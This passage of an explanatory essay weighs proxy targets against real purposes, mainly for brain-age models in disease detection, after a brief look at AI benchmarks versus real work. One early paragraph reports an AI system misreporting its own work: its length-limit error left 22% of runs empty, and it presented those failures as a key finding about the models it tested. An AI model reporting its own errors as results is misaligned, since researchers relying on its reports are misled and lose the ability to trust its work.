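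This only shows that a model can lead on benchmarks and still fall short at a job. Showing a trade-off, where raising the score makes a model worse at the job, would take step 2, with versions of one model that differ only in their training. The 65% averages also rest on only 11 tasks, so a single task that went from complete failure to complete success would add 9 points.

A single index can hide differences between skills that already show up in benchmark scores, before anyone tests real work. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Fable 5.1 scored 164, but on software engineering alone GPT-6 Astra scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167.

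Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks diverge from real work because they tend to contain tasks that are easy to grade, their designers often calibrate them against earlier AI rather than people, and developers sometimes train models for them. One of the errors they found would be hard for an automatic test to catch. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

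Measures of how well a model serves its real purpose also need scrutiny. Hong and colleagues removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt. This keeps the test difficult, but their choice of tasks also partly explains why none was fully automated.

The right scoring rule also depends on how the model will be used. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a pass rate, the share of real freelance projects in which human judges rated the AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's. The best result was 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5, up from 2.5% when the benchmark began. A company that wants to hand over whole projects needs this pass rate, but partial credit suits one whose staff will correct the model's drafts.

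Outside reviewers can check some of this before anyone relies on a score. Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks, verified one, and found three flawed. It didn't have enough information to reach a verdict on the other four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

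## What should a model be trained to predict instead?

A developer who has scans of about a hundred patients with a single disease that clearly changes the brain should usually train a model to recognise that disease. Age remains a reasonable training target when the disease is subtle or rare, or when nobody knows in advance which disease to look for, but then the developer shouldn't choose between models by how accurately they predict age. Developers can also train models to predict later illness and death or how fast people's bodies decline, or they can avoid using a single target. Each alternative needs different data and, like chronological age, is an imperfect stand-in for health.

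### Keep age and choose the model differently

The easiest change is to train a series of age models as usual, then keep the one that best separates patients from controls, even if its MAE isn't the lowest. This takes few patients, because their data are used only to choose one number, such as the strength of the penalty, rather than a thousand weights. But the result can't be better than the best model in the series. In the two-feature model, even the heaviest penalty does worse than the best possible weights. The best penalty also differed between conditions in UK Biobank, so a model chosen for depression may be a poor choice for epilepsy.

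A developer can also look at which parts of the brain produce the gap. Sihag, Mateos and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Brain Age Prediction using coVariance Neural Networks*, built a network that makes this easy to see. It starts from the covariance matrix C, a table of how strongly the thicknesses of different brain regions vary together across people. If x lists one person's thickness in every region, the network's basic operation is

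z = h₀x + h₁Cx + h₂C²x + …

Multiplying by C replaces each region's value with a weighted sum of all the regions' values, giving the most weight to regions that usually vary with that region. Training changes only the h's. Two layers of these filters produce one number per region, and the predicted age is the unweighted average of those numbers. The network has 290 adjustable parameters for 148 regions.

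This design limits what the network can learn from age. Any thickness map is a sum of patterns (the eigenvectors of C), such as "thin everywhere" or "thin in the temporal lobes only". The filter multiplies each pattern by h₀ + h₁λ + h₂λ² + …, where λ is how much that pattern varies across people. Two patterns with similar λ are therefore multiplied by similar amounts, even if one predicts age much better. The most accurate two-feature model loses the disease signal by relying on one unusually stable region, which this network can't easily do.

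The researchers subtract the predicted age from each region's number to locate the source of a gap. If three regions give 70, 64 and 61 years, the prediction is 65 and the residuals are +5, −1 and −4. The researchers trained 100 networks on different subsets of 611 healthy people and compared these people's residuals with those of 194 people with dementia. The regions with consistently higher residuals in dementia included the entorhinal and parahippocampal regions, which Alzheimer's disease is known to damage. Untrained networks with random weights showed this pattern much less reliably, so learning to predict age did teach the networks something relevant to dementia.

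The networks predicted age barely better than guessing the average for everyone, with an MAE of 5.8 years compared with about 6.1. Yet Cohen's d for the gap between patients and healthy people was 0.94, and the gap had a correlation of 0.47 with the severity of dementia. *Explainable Brain Age Gap Prediction in Neurodegenerative Conditions Using Covariance Neural Networks* (Sihag, Mateos and Ribeiro, 2025) describes a later network that did even worse on age. Its MAE on 63 held-out people was 7.25 years, compared with roughly 6.7 for guessing the average. The mean gap was still 6.2 years in frontotemporal dementia and 2.5 in a group of rarer disorders that resemble Parkinson's. The published standard deviations give d values of about 1.7 and 0.9, and d was about 1.4 for Alzheimer's patients.

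So a model that captures almost nothing about age can detect disease well. But its prediction may be little more than overall cortical thickness, because in the 2023 study, healthy people's regional numbers lined up almost perfectly (0.987 out of 1) with the most variable pattern in C. Before adopting the network, a developer would want to know whether it detects disease better than average thickness does. The main analysis also computed C from healthy people and patients together, and the separation between the two groups was slightly smaller when C came from healthy people only.

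Judging a model by the brain regions it relies on also introduces a new proxy, because someone has to decide which regions are plausible. A model that found a real but unexpected effect would look wrong. These networks have one practical advantage that doesn't depend on that judgment. According to Sihag and colleagues, they can move between brain atlases with 100, 300 and 500 regions without retraining, and their MAE stays between 5.4 and 5.6 years.

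### Change the reference cohort

Snel and Schulz kept the target and the type of model but changed who was in the training set. They trained ridge regressions to predict age in 40,000 UK Biobank participants without the disease in question. They then estimated how much leaving out each person would raise d, removed the people with the highest estimates, and retrained the model.

Retraining the model 40,000 times would be slow, so they used a formula called an influence function:

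score of person j = ∇d · X · H⁻¹ · gⱼ

Reading from right to left, gⱼ is person j's pull on the model's weights during training. H measures how firmly everyone's data hold the weights in place, so H⁻¹gⱼ is proportional to how the weights would change if person j were removed from the training data. Multiplying by X, the measurements of a separate set of patients and controls, converts that change into changes in their predicted ages, and ∇d converts those into a change in Cohen's d. For ridge regression, the effect of removing a person can also be computed exactly, and the two methods' lists of the roughly 4,000 people to remove first differed by fewer than 50 people.

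Half of the patients and controls served only to compute the scores. The table shows d in the other half, averaged over ten repetitions.

| Disease | Model's input | Patients tested | d, full training set | d, top 10% removed | d, top 50% removed | Controls' MAE, before and after 10% removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple sclerosis | Brain scan | 84 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 3.16, 3.16 |
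| Cerebrovascular disease | Brain scan | 404 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 3.35, 3.35 |
| Type 2 diabetes | Blood | 1,000 | 0.60 | 1.44 | 1.66 | 9.93, 9.01 |
| Chronic kidney disease | Blood | 1,000 | 0.36 | 0.92 | 1.13 | 10.52, 9.36 |

Removing the same number of people at random changed almost nothing. Targeted removal gave a higher d than random removal in every repetition for every disease. The largest gains came from models that predict age from substances in the blood, which are weak age predictors to begin with. For brain age, the gain was substantial in multiple sclerosis and small in cerebrovascular disease.

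These results show that the trade-off between accuracy and detection can be avoided. The brain-age models got better at detecting disease without getting worse at predicting healthy people's ages, and the blood models improved at both. Because the 1,440 brain measurements overlap, many different sets of weights predict age about equally well, and some of those sets detect disease much better than others.

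The reason removal works is less clear. Snel and Schulz suspect that the people they removed had undiagnosed disease. In the diabetes analysis, the flagged people did have higher HbA1c, the standard measure of blood sugar control, which was not given to the model. But the difference was small (d = 0.16), so a flagged person would have higher HbA1c than their match only about 55% of the time.

The two-feature model suggests another explanation. Suppose the sensitive feature is 6 years too high in one member of the reference cohort because of undiagnosed disease, and 6 years too low in a healthy member by chance. Both people make the feature look noisy and lower its weight by the same amount, so they get the same score, and removing either one raises d. If so, the method would work even in a perfectly healthy cohort, because scoring with patients provides information about which features deserve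 more weight. The method would then be training on the disease indirectly. Running it on simulated data with no hidden illness would help settle this.

After the removal, the diabetes model looks very much like a disease detector. Patients' mean gap rose from 8.7 years to 25.4, which is implausibly large as an estimate of how much older a typical diabetic's body is than it should be. If the gap is really a diabetes score, it should be compared with a classifier trained directly on the same patients, but Snel and Schulz don't report that comparison.

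Each disease had a separate model, so nobody knows whether a cohort chosen for diabetes would make strokes easier or harder to detect. All the models used ridge regression and data from a single biobank.

The kidney result raises a question of fairness. The flagged people differed from the others more in ethnicity (d = −0.077) than in any metabolic marker, and Snel and Schulz can't tell whether this reflects real disease risk. If a developer removes many members of one ethnic group, the reference cohort represents that group less well, and healthy people in the group could get misleading gaps. Snel and Schulz see deleting individuals as a crude first use of the scores. They would prefer to use the flagged people's profiles to work out entry criteria for a reference cohort.

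### Train on the disease itself

If the developer already has patients' scans, the obvious step is to train on their diagnoses. *Mind the Gap: Does Brain Age Improve Alzheimer's Disease Prediction?* (Tan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared this with several ways of using a brain-age network trained on 53,542 people. The study used scans of 636 people with Alzheimer's disease and 636 healthy people, matched for age, sex and scanner. All the networks had the same architecture.

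The brain-age gap alone had an AUC of 0.70. The pretrained network appears to be the public package pyment, since Aguzin Parrilli and Belzunce list the same number of training scans for pyment. In Dörfel and colleagues' comparison, pyment had a d of 0.71, which corresponds to nearly the same AUC.

Tan and colleagues then trained the network further on the ages of healthy people from the new datasets. This reduced its MAE from 4.4 years to 3.5, a large improvement by the standards of the field, but the AUC of the gap rose only from 0.70 to 0.71.

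They also trained a simple classifier on the 64 numbers the network uses to describe each scan just before it predicts an age. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.84, so those numbers contain a good deal of information about Alzheimer's disease that the predicted age does not. Retraining the whole network on diagnoses raised the AUC to 0.93. A network trained only on diagnoses reached 0.92.

The age data might matter more when patients are scarce, so the researchers repeated the comparison with smaller training sets. Half of the people in each set were patients.

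| People with a known diagnosis | Classifier on the 64 numbers | Age network retrained on diagnoses | Network trained only on diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| 200 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 400 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 997 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

A network trained from scratch on 25 patients and 25 controls did about as well as the brain-age gap from a model trained on 53,542 ages. When trained on 100 people, it did better.

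The last two columns never differ significantly, but the pretrained network was ahead at every training-set size, by 0.05 with 50 people and 0.07 with 100. Results from such small training sets vary so much that the test could easily have missed a real difference of that size. Tan and colleagues' conclusion that starting from a brain-age model brings no improvement is therefore too strong. The results look more like a modest advantage that disappears once there are several hundred patients.

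Tan and colleagues tried a harder task, predicting which people with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's dementia within three years. A network trained directly on this outcome, with 448 people, had an AUC of only 0.60. A network that first learned to recognise existing Alzheimer's disease, and then used just 50 people with known outcomes, reached 0.73. Adding brain-age data made no difference. So training only on the right label can be worse than training first on a related one, if the related label is easier to learn.

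The main drawbacks of training a model on a disease are that it covers only that disease and that it learns whatever "diagnosis" means in the training data. Most people in an Alzheimer's study already have symptoms, so the model learns what established dementia looks like, which may not be what a memory clinic needs. Tan and colleagues also tested only one pretrained model and one disease. Alzheimer's causes severe brain shrinkage, and a subtler condition would need data from many more patients.

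### Train on outcomes or on the pace of ageing

Researchers who build clocks from DNA methylation encountered the accuracy problem early and changed what they trained the clocks to predict. *DunedinPACNI estimates the longitudinal Pace of Aging from a single brain image* describes three generations of these clocks. The first were trained on chronological age, the second on measures of health that predict death, and the third on how fast people age. Whitman, Elliott and colleagues (2025), in *An estimate of the pace of aging from a single brain scan*, group today's brain-age gap with the first generation.

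GrimAge belongs to the middle group. It uses methylation to estimate the levels of several blood proteins and how much a person has smoked, and combines these with age and sex to predict time until death. It predicted death best by far in the comparison of US adults. However, developers who use this target have to wait for people to die. Death also has many causes, so a clock trained on it may mostly reflect smoking and heart disease and be little use for finding an early brain disorder.

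DunedinPACE, from the newest group, was trained to predict something unusual: how fast a person's body is declining. The Dunedin Study has followed 1,037 people born in one New Zealand city in 1972 and 1973. At ages 26, 32, 38 and 45, researchers measured 19 indicators of how well the participants' hearts, lungs, kidneys, immune systems, metabolism and teeth were working. They averaged each person's rates of decline on these indicators into one number, the Pace of Aging, and trained DunedinPACE to estimate it from a single blood sample.

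DunedinPACNI does the same from a single brain scan. The researchers trained a linear model on 315 measurements from each of 860 members' scans, and the model kept 99 of those measurements. All the members were 45 when they were scanned, so the model couldn't improve its score by learning to predict age. This removes the central conflict in brain age, at least during training.

In members the model had not been trained on, its estimates correlated only moderately with the measured Pace of Aging, at 0.42, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. Even so, the estimates were associated with cognitive impairment and dementia in older people in other countries. Among 624 North Americans with normal cognition, 112 later developed mild cognitive impairment or dementia. People in the fastest-ageing 10% had a 61% higher risk than people with average scores. In 369 adults from five Latin American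 countries, scores separated dementia patients from healthy people about as well as in the North American data. *Replicated evidence for an accelerated rate of whole-body aging in schizophrenia* reports scores indicating faster ageing in patients than in healthy controls in three datasets, with standardised differences between 0.48 and 0.70.

The developers also compared DunedinPACNI with the brain-age gap from the brainageR package. DunedinPACNI's links with memory, frailty, disease and death were similar to the gap's or stronger. In UK Biobank, the hazard ratio for death was 1.32 for DunedinPACNI and 1.24 for the gap. The two measures correlated at only 0.31 there and predicted death better together (hazard ratio 1.50), so a clinic could reasonably use both. The developers registered their analysis plan in advance, but they were testing their own measure and compared it with only one brain-age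 package.

The measure tracks the pace of brain ageing only weakly. Faster scores went with faster shrinkage of the hippocampus, but the standardised association was 0.15 in the North American data and 0.09 in UK Biobank, where the score accounted for less than 1% of the variation in shrinkage between people. A single scan at 45 can also predict decline from features present since birth, if people with those features tend to age faster. So although the measure gives better warning of later illness than the brain-age gap does, it does not replace a second scan.

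The new training target is still a proxy, because it measures the decline of the rest of the body between ages 26 and 45. None of its 19 indicators measures the brain, so a disease that affects only the brain could leave the target unchanged. The model's scores have no units, and its developers advise against comparing them between datasets. Collecting the data for the target took two decades, so few other groups could produce one like it.

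### Keep every region's deviation

All the methods so far end in one number, which means that somebody has to decide how much each region counts. Normative modelling puts that decision off. It gives each brain measurement its own growth chart, like those for children's height, and scores a new person on every one:

z = (measured value − average for that age) / standard deviation at that age

Suppose a woman of 60 has a hippocampus of 3.2 cm³, and healthy women of 60 average 3.6 cm³ with a standard deviation of 0.3. Her hippocampus is 1.33 standard deviations below average (z = −1.33), which makes it smaller than those of about 91% of her peers. A doctor who suspects Alzheimer's disease can look at this number directly, whatever the rest of her brain looks like.

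Brain age is a simple form of normative modelling, as Snel and Schulz point out, but it gives only one deviation. In the original two-feature example, the sensitive feature's z-score detects the disease better than the most accurate age model, which combines both features.

Keeping all the deviations preserves the disease signal, but the developer still needs data from patients or good prior knowledge of the disease to find it. Suppose a disease lowers ten of 1,000 independent measurements by one standard deviation each. A doctor who knows which ten can add them up and separate patients from healthy people with a d of about 3.2. Adding up all 1,000 gives a d of about 0.32. Counting how many are more than two standard deviations below average does no better, with a d of about 0.29, because a healthy person has about 23 such measurements by chance. Real brain measurements aren't independent,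 so these figures are only illustrative.

The method needs only healthy people and their ages, and the same scores can later be used for any disease, which is a strong reason to store them. It uses unusualness as a proxy for poor health, so a harmless oddity gets an extreme score. Damage that is common at 80 counts as normal for that age, and undiagnosed illness in the reference cohort widens the normal range.

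### The options side by side

| Approach | Data needed beyond healthy scans and ages | Diseases covered | New proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age model chosen by d | Dozens to hundreds of patients | Mainly the one used for choosing | Separation in that patient sample |
| Age model judged by anatomy | Some patients, knowledge of the disease | Several | Experts' view of what looks plausible |
| Age model with selected cohort | Dozens to thousands of patients | One per cohort, as tested | Separation in that patient sample |
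| Disease classifier | About 100 patients for Alzheimer's, more for subtler diseases | One | Recorded diagnosis |
| GrimAge-type clock | Years of follow-up until death | Many, mostly fatal | Risk of death |
| DunedinPACNI | Decades of repeated body measurements (already collected) | Many | Bodily decline from 26 to 45 |
| Normative scores | None, until someone combines them | Any | Being unusual for one's age |

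Every approach relies on proxies. A diagnosis is much closer than a person's age to what a dementia clinic wants to know, but it still depends on what doctors noticed.

### When are there enough patients to switch?

The simplest way to train on a disease is to weight each measurement by the difference between patients' and controls' averages. With few patients those averages are noisy, and the noise adds up over all the measurements. Suppose there are k independent measurements, each with a standard deviation of 1, and n patients and n controls. Each measured difference is the true difference plus an error with variance 2/n. If D is the d that perfect weights would give, the classifier's d on new people is about

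d ≈ D² / √(D² + 2k/n)

Tan and colleagues' direct network had an AUC of 0.92, which corresponds to a D of about 2. With that D and 1,000 measurements, a developer would need about 80 patients and 80 controls to match a brain-age gap with a d of 0.75. A subtle condition requires far more people. For depression, Liang and colleagues found a gap with a d of 0.28. If perfect weights would give a D of only 0.5, matching that gap would take about 3,700 patients and 3,700 controls.

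The number of patients needed is proportional to the number of measurements, k, so using fewer measurements also helps. If 20 measurements together keep the whole signal, the depression classifier needs about 73 patients. This is why a network that has already learned to describe scans in 64 numbers needs so few labels. The formula doesn't account for correlations between measurements or for methods better than simple averaging, so its answers are only rough estimates.

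This suggests that a plentiful proxy label such as age is justified when a model would need thousands of labels for its real purpose, or when it has to cover diseases that nobody has specified. Age labels can also prepare a model by teaching it how scans differ, so that the developer can then use the few labels for the real purpose to teach it which differences matter. Developers of language models do much the same when they train on huge amounts of text before fine-tuning on a small set of good answers. In both cases, the scarce labels should determine what the model finally learns to predict.

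A closer proxy for the real target usually helps more than a larger dataset. Age labels for 53,542 people did not detectably improve a network that had learned from fewer than 1,000 people with and without Alzheimer's disease. When the proxy is distorted, as medical costs were in the health-care algorithm, more data only makes the model learn the distortion more precisely.

Collecting scarce labels is worthwhile when the model targets a specific disease and a wrong answer would have serious consequences. Even a developer who keeps age as the target should collect a few hundred, because nobody can tell a good age model from a bad one without them. A developer with enough patients to select a reference cohort should also train a direct classifier on those patients, then keep whichever method does better on people neither has used.

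### When to stop optimising

A purpose measure can be over-optimised too, so developers with patient data should stop training when the measure stops improving on people whose data did not guide the training. In Snel and Schulz's experiment, removing more people from the training set always raises d in the half of the patients used for scoring. In the other half, d for cerebrovascular disease rose to 0.40 when they removed a quarter of the training set and fell to 0.39 when they removed half. A widening gap between the two halves suggests that the developer is fitting the model to particular patients.

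Without patient data, there is no reliable way to tell when to stop improving accuracy. A sensible precaution is to treat models as equally good if their MAEs differ by less than the noise between training runs, and to choose among them on other grounds, such as stability across scanners or response to simulated damage. Reducing the error by a final tenth of a year is hard to justify when it can make the model much worse at detecting disease.

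### What to watch after release

Hospitals should not rely on the MAE to check whether a deployed model still works. The multiple sclerosis model had an MAE of 3.16 years for healthy people both before and after the change that raised its d from 0.67 to 0.87. An equally large drop in d could also leave the MAE unchanged.

A better routine starts by measuring the brain-age gaps of healthy people on each scanner. If their gaps have a standard deviation of 4 years, the average of 100 people is accurate to about 0.4 years, so a one-year shift after a software update would be noticeable. The hospital should repeat this check separately for men and women and for different ethnic groups, because an overall average can hide a bias that affects a small group. *Aging as an active player in Alzheimer's Disease Classification* warns that most brain-age models come from mainly white samples and can give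 biased predictions for other people.

Measuring how well the model serves its purpose requires new diagnoses, and the results will be biased if the model's predictions determine who gets tested. Suppose a clinic sends only patients with large gaps for an amyloid test. Every case it finds will have a large gap, so the model will appear to catch every case, while those it missed never enter the records. The clinic can prevent this by also testing a random sample of patients with small gaps. If it tests 50 of them and finds no amyloid, the true rate in that group is probably below 6%. That is a rather loose limit for 50 expensive tests, and a tighter one requires testing more people.

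Finally, someone should keep checking whether the model is still used for its original purpose. A hospital that bought it to screen for dementia may start using it to track patients in a drug trial, and evidence that it works for screening is only weak evidence that it works for tracking. The new use needs its own purpose measure, and possibly a different training target.
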